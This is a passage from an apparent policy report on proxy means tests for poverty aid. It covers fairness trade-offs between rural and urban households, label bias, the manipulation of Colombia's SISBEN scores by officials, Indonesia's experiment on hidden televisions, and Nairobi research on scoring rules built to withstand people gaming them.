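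Separate cutoffs for rural and urban households can make their exclusion errors equal. This moves 83 places from rural to urban households, so 38 poor rural households lose aid and 30 poor urban ones gain it. The programme then reaches 387 poor households instead of 395, about 2% fewer. The drop would be larger if the groups' poverty rates were further apart.

Equal exclusion errors still leave the programme selecting 36% of rural households and 25% of urban ones, and nearly half of the urban recipients are not poor. No choice of cutoffs can remove every difference. For any group, there are two ways to calculate the share of households that are both poor and selected, and they must agree:

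(1 − inclusion error) × selection rate = (1 − exclusion error) × poverty rate.

Selection rates, exclusion errors and inclusion errors can all be equal across the groups only if the groups have the same poverty rate or the programme reaches no poor households. Here one group's poverty rate is twice the other's, so equalising both kinds of error would require selecting its households at twice the rate. Equalising selection rates and exclusion errors would make the inclusion errors differ.

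*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found similar systematic urban–rural biases in prediction errors, using real data from ten countries. Maps that rely on how built-up a place looks can miss poor people in cities.

### Who chooses the standard

Given the equation above, officials have reason to disagree about which fairness standard should apply. A mayor could object that urban families get too few places, while a rural councillor could object that too many urban recipients are not poor, and both would be citing accurate figures.

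Noriega Campero proposes a decision-support tool that lets social institutions design their own targeting rules. A housing agency and a school-meals programme may well have different priorities. But a family could then count as poor under one institution's rules and not the other's, and would have to work out which institution to complain to.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes narrowing the choice by discarding any rule if another would do better for one group without doing worse for another. It then picks the fairest of those left, though somebody still has to define "fairest". In the example, this would discard none of the three rules, because they all rank households within each area in the same order. They differ only in how they divide the 600 places between the areas, so one area can gain places only if the other loses them.

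The public may accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of equity. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, surveyed 1,532 Americans about advertising for a welfare programme. Advertising in Spanish cost more per enrolment, so a campaign that maximised enrolments reached few Spanish speakers. Respondents generally preferred fewer total enrolments if more Spanish speakers enrolled. But they were judging an advertising budget, and might feel differently if a named poor family lost its payment to achieve parity.

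*Designing equitable algorithms* warns that popular fairness constraints can conflict with people's welfare. The 2% loss in the example is one such conflict. A government might reasonably accept this loss, but it should know that eight fewer poor households would receive aid.

### Putting the group in the formula

A formula that leaves out group membership can still treat groups unequally. In the example, ignoring location left the rural poor much more likely to be missed. A programme also needs to know which group each household belongs to before it can set separate cutoffs. The same trait can mean different things in different places, so Grosh and colleagues suggest separate models where regions differ enough. Colombia has moved in this direction. The first SISBEN used one national model, the second had separate urban and rural models, and the third had models for 14 cities, other urban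 areas and the countryside.

One objection to separate cutoffs is that two households with identical answers can get different decisions. An urban household can get a place while a rural one with a lower predicted income is refused. That is hard to defend to the rural family, even if the rule treats the rural poor as a group no worse than the urban poor. Another objection is statistical, since each extra model has fewer households to learn from. This matters less with Colombia's sample than with Costa Rica's.

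The objections are stronger for ethnicity or religion than for location. A government would have to record the trait for every applicant, and could use the list for something else. But if nobody records ethnicity, it is hard to find out whether a programme misses the poor of one ethnic group more often than those of others. One compromise is to collect the trait in a confidential sample survey, use it to audit the model, and keep it out of the registry.

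### When the label is unfair

These comparisons all assume the label is correct, so they cannot reveal label bias, a systematic error in the label that affects some groups more than others. Even the way the survey adjusts for household size can cause it.

Suppose a widow living alone consumes $60 a month and a family of four consumes $160. The family is poorer per head, at $40. But four people can share a roof, a stove and a lamp, so some economists divide consumption by the square root of household size instead. This gives $60 for the widow and $80 for the family, which makes the widow poorer. A model trained on consumption per head would put the family first, and an audit using the same measure would count that as correct.

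Age and disability raise the same difficulty. Dividing household spending by the number of people assumes a baby needs as much as an adult. A household that spends $30 of its $150 on taxis to a clinic may appear as well off as a neighbour that spends the whole $150 on food and rent. If the survey has no question about the extra costs of disability, collecting more of the same data will not correct this.

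Georgia had to make such a choice when it revised the score for its main anti-poverty programme in 2014 and 2015. The score combines a prediction of consumption with a "needs index", which converts a household's members into a number of equivalent adults. The government updated both, changed the benefits, and tested the new rules on several thousand households before introducing them. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes which households gained and lost.

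| Type of household | Share of all households | Share of newly eligible | Share of newly ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 44% | 22% | 79% |
| Three or more children | 9% | 28% | 5% |
| Headed by a woman | 26% | 29% | 38% |
| Rural | 51% | 77% | 72% |

The revision moved eligibility from households without children to large families. The table cannot show whether this corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one, because that depends on how much a child or a pensioner needs. The government evidently thought some losses were too large, since it added compensation for pensioners living alone, people with disabilities and people displaced within the country. Testing the rules by group let it see these losses before they affected most families.

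### Counting some mistakes as worse than others

Dietrich and colleagues, who count mistakes as worse when they harm poorer households, give each household a weight of

(z / y)^ρ,

where z is the poverty line, y is the household's consumption per head, and ρ sets how much society dislikes inequality. If ρ is 0, every household has a weight of 1 and it makes no difference who receives the money. If ρ is 0.7, a dollar counts for 1.6 at half the poverty line and 0.6 at twice the line. The Bangladesh comparison used a much steeper scale, equivalent to a ρ of 3. The welfare loss is the percentage by which a model's payments do less good than the same budget would do with perfect targeting.

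On this measure, a more accurate model can do worse. In Malawi, gradient boosting explained 62% of the variation in consumption, compared with 58% for linear regression, and classified slightly more households correctly, but it produced the larger welfare loss. The main reason was the size of the payments. A model that classes more households as poor divides a fixed budget into smaller payments. When Dietrich and colleagues paid a fixed share of households instead, most of the gap between the models disappeared.

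The simulations for Costa Rica and Colombia also fixed the number of places, so this effect does not arise in them. But their error rates do not show whether the additional households reached were the poorest or just under the line.

Dietrich and colleagues then measured how much harm errors in the label cause, using an experiment in Tanzania that had randomly given about 4,000 households one of eight consumption questionnaires. Some households kept diaries, which are generally more accurate, and others answered from memory. The share of households below $1.25 a day per person was 37% in the diary group and 44% in the memory group. Answers from memory were least accurate in large households, where one person has to report what everybody else consumed.

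The researchers trained one model on the diaries and another on the remembered figures, then tested both on the same households, treating the diaries as the truth. The two models were about equally precise. But the model trained on remembered figures classed 53% of households as poor, compared with 39% for the other, which would make each payment about a quarter smaller. Its welfare loss was up to 5 percentage points higher. An audit that relied on remembered consumption would not have detected this difference, which was nearly 30% of the total loss. The undetected share rose to almost half when the researchers treated only the most closely supervised diaries as the truth, though only 105 test households had kept such a diary.

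Smaller households bore most of the harm. Welfare loss differed between the two models by about 8 points for smaller households and less than 3 for larger ones. The model trained on the understated figures had learned to favour large households.

The second case study, on survey timing, used Malawi's 2004–05 survey, which interviewed different households throughout the year. Measured poverty was 61% in the harvest season and 69% in the lean season. Dietrich and colleagues trained a model on each season and tested both on harvest-season households. The lean-season model correctly classified 77% of them and the harvest-season model 80%, but at a ρ of 0.7 the welfare loss differed by almost 5 points. Switching models changed the decision for 16% of smaller households and 5% of larger ones.

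Calling the lean-season model biased is a little unfair, since the researchers acknowledge that they had no definitive reason to test on the harvest season. For a programme meant to get families through the hungry months, the lean season may be the better label.

CERDI's *A very poor means test?* is more reassuring about survey errors, finding that they have at most a limited effect on household rankings and exaggerate a PMT's accuracy mainly when the programme uses an absolute poverty line. This fits much of what happened in Tanzania, where the faulty label mostly changed how many households looked poor. A programme that pays a fixed number of households would probably avoid much of the harm, but it could still rank some small households behind large ones that consume more per head.

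*Shooting a Moving Target*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, has since reported a test of this kind on Colombia's registry, following a sample of registered households before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. Updating the PMT data did not improve social welfare, but loosening the cutoff did, even though it let in more households that were not poor. Adding information about recent shocks also raised welfare during the crisis, while limiting how far the programme had to expand.

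## Colombia and Indonesia: changing the answers on the form

Local officials in Colombia had worked out how to lower a family's score years before researchers tested new models on the country's household registry. In Indonesia, an experiment tested whether families stop buying things that might count against them.

Households can give false answers or actually change their circumstances, as described earlier. In a third kind of manipulation, an official alters the record, with or without the household's knowledge. A false report costs the programme money, and a real change can also make the family worse off if it gives up a cow or a decent toilet. Inspecting homes more closely will not stop an official from changing the answers afterwards.

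Both countries used simple formulas that add up fixed weights for each answer. Much of what happened could also happen with a more flexible model, since false answers on the same form would distort its scores too. Aiming precisely for the cutoff would probably be harder, because an official can work out by hand which answers to change in a points formula but not in a model made of hundreds of decision trees. An official with a copy of the software could still try different answers until the score was low enough.

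### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia used the first version of SISBEN, its household registry and score, from 1994 to 2003. It scored each family from 0 (the poorest) to 100, based on about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education, family members and income. Like Chile's first scoring card, it measured general living conditions and did not predict consumption. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for a range of other programmes.

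The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the scores. Municipalities decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers themselves.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. The number of interviews jumped before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Many people thought being interviewed was enough to qualify for benefits, so a mayor could win favour just by sending out interviewers.

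Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap widened until 2003. In the version published in 2011, Camacho and Conover call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt.

### Bunching at the cutoff

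Families that score 46 live in much the same conditions as those that score 48, so there should be similar numbers of each. If the number drops suddenly at 47, somebody has probably been moving families across the cutoff. Economists call this pattern bunching.

Camacho and Conover measured it by taking the share of a municipality's interviews that scored up to three points below the cutoff, subtracting the share that scored up to three points above, and dividing by three. If a town holds 1,000 interviews, with 75 scores in each range, the measure is zero. If an official then moves 30 people from just above the cutoff to just below it, the counts become 105 and 45, and the measure rises to 2% of interviews per point. But if the official instead lowers 30 people from 60 to 31, the measure stays at zero, because neither score is near the cutoff.

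The test therefore detects people who know the formula and change no more than they need to. Families who hide possessions without knowing the weights lower their scores by varying amounts, which moves the whole distribution down but doesn't create a sudden drop at 47.

Camacho and Conover also checked several innocent explanations for the drop. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had little reason to lie, and found no drop at 47 in any of them. This makes the recession of 1999 an unlikely cause. The formula itself doesn't produce a drop either, because the number of answer combinations that lead to each score, out of roughly 16 billion in total, changes smoothly around the cutoff. Municipalities also hadn't become better at finding poor neighbourhoods, since the mix of neighbourhoods they visited stayed fairly constant.

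Bunching also makes it harder to tell whether a programme works. Evaluators often compare people just below a cutoff with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. If officials have chosen who falls below, the two groups may differ in political connections as well as in access to health insurance.

### Who changed the answers

The evidence against officials is clearer than the evidence against families. On a single day, one municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods with a score of 31. Their records listed identical schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. It is very unlikely that neighbours produced these records by copying one another, or that a dishonest interviewer did so without a superior noticing. The bunching test would have missed these people because 31 is well below the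 cutoff.

Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of another family in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey. Most of them (91%) were interviewed after 1997. Grosh and Baker picked the cheating households at random in their simulation, so it did not allow for manipulation this well targeted.

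Most of the manipulation involved changing the answers, not the final score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores also bunched below 47. An auditor who only checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong. But four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce.

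Discrepancies in the income part of the score are harder to interpret. The software measured income in multiples of the minimum wage, and the data-entry clerk had to type in that year's minimum wage. Entering too high a figure would make families look poorer. In 720 of the 785 municipalities with records, the income part of some scores did not match the recalculation. Because the errors were so widespread, many may have been accidental.

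The link to elections supports the view that politicians were involved. Bunching was greater in the six months before an election in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A winning margin about 18 percentage points smaller went with 0.18 standard deviations more bunching. This modest effect did not appear in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or run for another post later. Bunching was slightly smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were more community organisations, which might have made cheating riskier.

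Households may also have lied. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding their belongings and borrowing children for the interview.

### Three million lowered scores

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, when Colombia had about 40 million inhabitants. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

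That figure measures spending on people who should not have qualified, which may differ from what the poorest lost. Lowering one family's score did not raise anyone else's, so a family that truly scored 30 still qualified. It lost out if the people who wrongly qualified used up places or money that would otherwise have gone to its care.

Some of the people who gained were probably poor. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 had an average income of about $49 a month, adjusted for prices. Those who scored 25 or less averaged $36, and those who scored 75 or more averaged $682. If officials mostly moved people from just above the cutoff to below it, the money went to families whose incomes were much closer to those of the poorest than to those of the rich. Camacho and Conover accept that manipulation could have increased welfare if the people it helped were in need.

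A government could have achieved that more fairly by raising the cutoff. A higher cutoff would have applied to everyone with the same score, whereas a mayor who lowers scores in return for votes can choose between two equally poor families based on how they are likely to vote.

### The secret formula

The second SISBEN, introduced from 2003, had a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. The new score no longer used income, which was easy to misstate, and relied most on the official grade of a family's neighbourhood. That grade later showed signs of manipulation too, and the third version dropped it. Camacho and Conover also cite a 2008 study that documented individuals manipulating the second version despite the secret formula.

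By the third version, municipalities still interviewed families, but the National Planning Department (DNP) calculated the scores centrally, so a local official could no longer test answers on the office computer and see the result at once. Central scoring did not prevent false answers. *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), the plan for the fourth version from the government's economic and social policy council (CONPES), still listed manipulated and outdated information among the registry's main faults.

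The fourth version, in use since March 2021 according to Ámbito Jurídico (2024), added a prediction of income. The plan also called for checks against other government databases and penalties for false information. Such checks can catch a false answer even if everyone knows the formula, but they can also flag honest people. Lopez (2020) reports in *Experimenting with Poverty*, published by the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, that the DNP marked 653,000 cases for verification because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. Lopez thought this might reflect problems in the state's own databases as much as fraud. An official in Barranquilla warned in El Cronista's *Es oficial* that the DNP removes people from the registry if their records stay blocked for three months.

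Fundación Karisma also asked the DNP how it had chosen the variables and how it predicted income. The DNP refused, saying that disclosure could lead people to falsify their information and so endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country". Lopez objected that the state was demanding more and more data from poor people, who could not find out how it scored them. The formula was still confidential in August 2025, according to Fundación Karisma (2025).

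The DNP's concern about fraud is reasonable, given what happened after 1997. But the people who misused the formula then were officials who had received it from the government, so keeping it from families would not have stopped them. Secrecy also makes manipulation harder for outsiders to prove. Camacho and Conover could see the bunching from the scores alone, but they needed the formula to rule out other explanations, find impossible scores and show that somebody had changed the underlying answers. The fourth version also classifies people into groups instead of giving them a score, as Pabón explains in a presentation on the reform, so anyone who sees only the groups cannot run the bunching test.

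Even if the weights are not published, a family that can see its record can check the decision by looking for false answers. *Datos y dignidad*, López Solano's guide to the fair use of SISBEN data, lists the right to correct, complete and update one's information among its requirements.

Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) has since made secrecy harder to defend. In *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025), it held that public bodies should disclose as much as possible about the systems they use to make decisions, and it criticised lower courts for accepting a claim of secrecy without weighing it properly. The ruling led the country's inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) to issue a directive on transparency, *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025). But the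 court did not require full disclosure in every case. Judges still have to balance openness against other rights and interests, which could include preventing fraud.

### Indonesia's television question

Indonesia has never published its formula, but families can see from the questions what the government might be counting. Hanna and Olken calculated that if households fully understood the formula and responded to it, the formula would act like a tax of about 15% on consumption. A tax of that size could plausibly discourage people from buying things.

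Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether the questions used to choose aid recipients change households' behavior. In 2015 Indonesia's government was about to survey 25 million households for the census it uses to choose recipients. The researchers had two questions added to the form, with the version of each chosen at random for each of the country's 34 provinces. One question asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the home, and the other about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. Most questions reappear from one census to the next, so a family asked about its television could expect to be asked again.

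About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had included the television question, the share of households that reported owning a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower. About 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15%. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on reported ownership.

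The researchers then obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85–90% of the market for large flat-screen televisions. For actual ownership to fall by 15% in six months, sales would have had to drop by 61%. The researchers instead estimated that sales rose by about 5%, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. They conclude that at least 96% of the decline in reported ownership came from changes in what people reported rather than what they bought.

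The evidence for the sales result is stronger than the evidence for the fall in reported ownership. The fall is clearly statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for earlier differences between districts. Without those adjustments, it is no longer significant once the researchers correct for having tested four items.

The researchers suggest, tentatively, that people hid televisions but not the other items because a flat screen was easy to put in a box and looked like a sign of wealth. They re-estimated the government's formula with the four items included and found that, for many owners, denying the television would have raised the chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. The government's actual formula used none of the added questions, so hiding a television didn't help anyone qualify, but families couldn't have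 known that because the formula was secret.

The survey in which people under-reported their televisions had no role in choosing recipients. This is a problem for proxy means tests, which are built from surveys that people are assumed to answer honestly because their answers do not affect who gets aid. Households may not believe that nothing is at stake, or may not distinguish one government interviewer from another. The experiment cannot show how much people lied in the census itself, because the census did not ask about televisions in the provinces used for comparison.

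### How far the television result goes

Banerjee and colleagues give good evidence that adding a question about televisions to a long form does not stop people buying them, but weaker evidence about other rules. The formula drew on 34 housing traits and assets, so each one mattered little, and families did not know the weights. The researchers acknowledge that a programme with a single simple test might cause more real changes in behaviour. GiveDirectly's early programmes, for example, paid households that had a thatched roof. A family might well delay buying a metal roof if it knew that keeping the thatched one would bring in hundreds of dollars.

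The experiment also had no group of provinces with a published formula, so it cannot show that secrecy prevented real changes. People may prefer hiding a television to going without one. Toilets and rooms are harder to hide, so it is somewhat reassuring that their reported numbers did not fall. But six months is a short time to see whether families put off building.

The SIM card result is less informative. The researchers had subscriber numbers from the phone companies for each province, but with only 34 provinces the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable fall. They relied partly on the survey, in which reported SIM card ownership barely changed. For a programme like Togo's, it would be more useful to test whether people change how they use their phones when their calls determine their payments.

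Hiding possessions is unlikely to help the very poorest, who have few to hide. If a programme has a fixed number of places, a family that hides its television can take a place from a family that has never owned one.

### More questions and a corrupt official

A long form makes each false answer by a household less valuable, but it may not protect against a corrupt official. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) uses a theoretical model to show that adding poverty indicators can make targeting worse when the official who applies the test takes bribes. More indicators make the test more accurate in theory but can make it harder to enforce.

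In an invented example of how this could happen, a village has 300 benefit cards to give out. An honest official who used only the type of roof would give 150 cards to poor households, and one who used ten traits would give them 200. An inspector can check roofs from the street, so a corrupt official dares to sell only 30 cards under the simple rule. Checking ten traits means repeating the interview, so the official sells 120 under the longer rule. In both cases, none of the buyers are poor, and the remaining cards are given out according to the rule.

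| | Roof only | Ten traits |
|---|---|---|
| Cards for poor households, honest official | 150 | 200 |
| Cards sold | 30 | 120 |
| Cards for poor households, corrupt official | 135 | 120 |

The longer form does better only if the official sells fewer than about a third of the cards under it. How many are sold depends on the inspectors and the penalties, which a test of the formula on survey data doesn't measure.

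Niehaus and colleagues then studied how officials in India handed out Below Poverty Line cards, which entitle households to benefits. Households that were less eligible under the rules paid larger bribes and were less likely to get a card, so the rules had some influence even on corrupt officials. But both effects were weak, and officials broke the rules widely, according to a longer summary of *Targeting with Agents*. These findings support the conditions the theory needs, but they do not show that a shorter list of indicators would have reached more poor people in India.

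Colombia's experience fits the theory in one respect, because officials produced thousands of eligible families by copying answers even though the form had about two dozen questions. Adding questions would have made the score more accurate for honest records, but copying forty answers is as easy as copying twenty-four. Central checks for duplicate records would have caught the 45,000 people with a score of 31, whether the score came from a simple formula or a complex model.

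A programme can also give officials less to falsify. Paying everyone in the poorest areas removes the household form, but in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, reducing extreme poverty to 1% costs 45% more when targeting relies only on location. Politicians also still have a reason to interfere in which areas count as poor. Another approach, which researchers tried in Nairobi, keeps individual scores but trains the rule to account for people changing their behaviour.

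## Nairobi: a scoring rule trained to expect manipulation

In late 2019 and early 2020, smartphone owners in Nairobi could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week, about $10, if an app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Some of them saw the exact formula. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested whether a rule could stay accurate after people had read it. They trained what they call a strategy-robust rule on how people were likely to behave once it was in force, whereas an ordinary rule learns only from how people behaved beforehand. Although the experiment was not an aid programme, it scored people on their phone use, as Togo's model did, and paid them according to the score.

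### Two households and one rule

Suppose changing a recorded behaviour by d units costs a household ½ × c × d² in effort or inconvenience, where c measures how hard the change is for that household. Each extra unit then costs more than the last. If the rule pays β per unit, the household stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which is at

d = β / c.

When a rule scores several behaviours, as most do, the costs of changing them form a matrix C, with extra entries for whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. In an October 2025 manuscript of the same paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight show that the behaviours shift by C⁻¹β, the inverse of the cost matrix times the rule's weights.

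In an invented example, a programme pays 2 per unit of some behaviour that tends to go with need. Household A starts at 10 units and household B at 12, so they should receive 20 and 24. A's cost of changing the behaviour is 0.5, so it moves up by 4 units to 14 and collects 28. B's cost is 5, so it moves up by only 0.4 to 12.4 and collects 24.8, which is less than A receives even though B is needier.

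If both households had a cost of 0.5, they would move to 14 and 16. They would stay in the same order, and the programme could recover the overpayment by reducing every payment by 8. In this model, manipulation distorts the ranking only because some people find it easier than others.

The strategy-robust rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is what a person should receive, x is their natural behaviour and α is a fixed payment. Ordinary least squares minimises the same expression without the C⁻¹β. For households A and B, the best weight falls from 2 to about 0.56, and the fixed payment rises from zero to about 15.5. A then moves to 11.1 and B to 12.1, and they receive 21.7 and 22.3. The order is right again, but payments that should differ by 4 differ by only 0.6. The robust rule protects itself mainly by giving the behaviour less weight, so it also gives less extra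 money to the needier household.

### Why retraining may not settle

A programme that doesn't know how hard it is for people to change their behaviour could instead collect new data after each round and refit its rule. After the first round, A is at 14 and B at 12.4, so the behaviour now seems to be associated with less need, and the refitted rule deducts 2.5 per unit. A then drops to 5 and B to 11.5. The next rule pays about 0.6 per unit, and the one after that about 4.5. Every rule fits the previous round's data perfectly, but the weight never settles, because no weight leads to behaviour that would produce the same weight when the rule is refitted.

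Computer scientists study this problem as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the data it is about. According to the 2025 manuscript, a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues set out conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a final rule. That rule is the best response only to the behaviour it produces. A different rule might do better by producing different behaviour, and the strategy-robust method searches for such a rule.

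Björkegren and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation of 10,000 people, each with three behaviours. The first behaviour best predicted what each person should receive and was also the easiest to change. A random half of the people could change all three behaviours ten times more easily than the rest.

| Rule | Weights on the three behaviours | Squared error in training | Squared error in use |
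|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Refitted once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Refitted again on the latest data only | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Refitted again on all data so far | 0.02, 0.40, 0.79 | 8.56 | 10.11 |
| The same after 1,000 rounds | 0.36, 0.60, −0.05 | 7.98 | 7.19 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

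Ordinary least squares fails so badly because people who find manipulation easy raise the first behaviour by about 30 units, when its natural standard deviation is 1. Their payments are therefore about 90 too high, which gives a squared error of more than 8,000.

The robust rule's advantage over retraining is smaller than the largest numbers suggest. A programme that kept all its old data when retraining would end up almost as accurate, although the first two rounds would be disastrous. In aid, each of those rounds could mean years of paying the wrong families. The robust rule is also a poor predictor by normal standards, because manipulation makes most of the information in the behaviours unusable. The simulation's settings imply that paying everyone the same amount would give a squared error of about 10, and the robust rule removes only about a third of that.

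LASSO, the ordinary method in the Nairobi experiment, is a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes the least useful ones to zero. The penalty does not depend on how easily people can change a behaviour. In a second simulation, with two behaviours, LASSO first dropped the one that was harder to change, because it was slightly less predictive. The robust rule moved weight towards that behaviour.

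### Measuring what people can change

The method needs an estimate of how hard each behaviour is to change. To estimate this, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 adults through the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. In some weeks participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward or deduction for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening.

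Texts were the easiest behaviour to change. The estimated costs imply that a reward of one US cent (about one shilling) per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while the same reward per outgoing call would lead them to make about two more calls. The number of calls received was harder to change than the number made, because it depends on other people. Day-to-day variation in a person's phone use was harder still to change.

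People also differed in how easy they found manipulation. It was about 9% easier for those who described their technical skills as advanced. When differences the researchers could not explain are included, it was twice as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of ability as for one at the 10th. This spread reversed the order of households A and B.

The researchers could not reliably measure how most behaviours affect one another, so they set those entries in the cost matrix to zero. Some of the effects were probably real. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them.

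### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last weeks of the study, the app paid participants for appearing to have a characteristic such as a high income, above-average intelligence or many friends. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary or a robust rule, and either hid the formula or showed it with a calculator for trying out different behaviours. Each rule used at most three behaviours.

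The ordinary income rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust income rule deducted only 0.107 for each text sent, paid nothing for texts received, and deducted 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening. It paid almost as much as the ordinary rule for calls, which are harder to change.

For each rule, the researchers compared what people received with what they should have received given their actual characteristic. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large mistakes more weight. The errors across all the characteristics were as follows.

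| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

The 2025 manuscript reports that error was 9.3% higher with a disclosed robust rule than with a hidden ordinary one ($4.13 against $3.78). This comparison is relevant to an agency that now keeps an ordinary formula secret and is considering switching to a robust rule and disclosing it at the same time. The robust rule's own error rose by 11% when people could see it.

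With both formulas disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real people had seen the rules and had money to gain. But the percentages may not hold elsewhere, for several reasons.

The researchers favoured characteristics for which the ordinary and robust rules differed enough to be worth comparing, and they acknowledge in the 2026 appendix that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. Disclosure did much less damage to the ordinary rule for income, the characteristic closest to what an aid programme predicts, raising its error by about 4%. The robust income rule's advantage of $0.19 was well within the margin of error, with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule.

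In one of the researchers' own checks, disclosure also did not appear to make either rule worse. They repeated the analysis using only people whom the app had never previously paid to change the behaviours in the rule. The robust rule still did better when the formulas were disclosed, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. Errors were higher when the formulas were hidden, at $4.41 and $5.12. The figures for hidden formulas are imprecise, and the check still leaves the robust rule's advantage better supported than the 23% or the 9.3%.

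Those figures also changed between versions of the paper. A July 2023 revision of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), as the paper was then called, reported that disclosure worsened the ordinary rule by 17% and the robust rule by 6%. It estimated the loss from switching from a secret system to a disclosed one at less than 8%. The experiment had ended in January 2020, so the changes must come from the analysis.

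The behavioural model predicted an error of about $7.80 for the disclosed ordinary rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was close, at $4.03 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that invite manipulation, and that it may not need precise cost estimates.

### Cheaper ways to find the costs

An aid agency would find the experiment awkward to copy. It would have to pay a few randomly chosen families for having worse roofs or toilets to learn how easily families can change them.

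As an alternative to the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues described it to 158 online workers and 13 experts and asked how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given reward. In the experiment, the hardest of the seven behaviours used in the income and intelligence rules was about 100 times as hard to change as the easiest. The survey answers implied a ratio of only about 1.5. Only 17% of respondents had spent time in Kenya. The researchers had planned to survey the experiment's participants but ran out of time.

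Even these poor estimates helped with one of the two rules. The researchers also tried a simpler approach, fitting an ordinary rule after removing the half of the behaviours that were easiest to change. The table shows the errors their model predicts for each formula once it is public.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Ordinary, without the easiest half of behaviours | $3.602 | $4.991 |
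| Robust, with costs from the survey | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | $3.591 | $4.975 |

When the rule predicts income, using survey estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate achieves about four-fifths of the predicted improvement, and dropping the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate achieves nearly all of it. Neither shortcut helps when the rule predicts intelligence. Many aid formulas already do something similar to the second shortcut by leaving out traits that an official cannot verify. In Nairobi, however, the researchers knew which behaviours to drop only because of the experiment.

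The intelligence column also shows that phone data were weak predictors. The rule was meant to pay $10 to the half of participants with above-average test scores and nothing to the rest. Paying everyone $5 would have had an error of $5.00, and even the best rule reduced that error by less than 1%. Ten phone behaviours together explained about 3% of the variation in income, while Togo's phone model explained about 17% of the variation in its poverty label. A programme with a more informative model can lose more accuracy when people start manipulating it.

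### Larger stakes and lower scores

The incentives in Nairobi were smaller than the headline reward of $10 suggests. The estimated costs imply that a typical participant who saw the ordinary income formula would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call, which would earn them about 5 cents. On average, participants who saw an income formula did make more calls and send fewer texts, but the estimated changes were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

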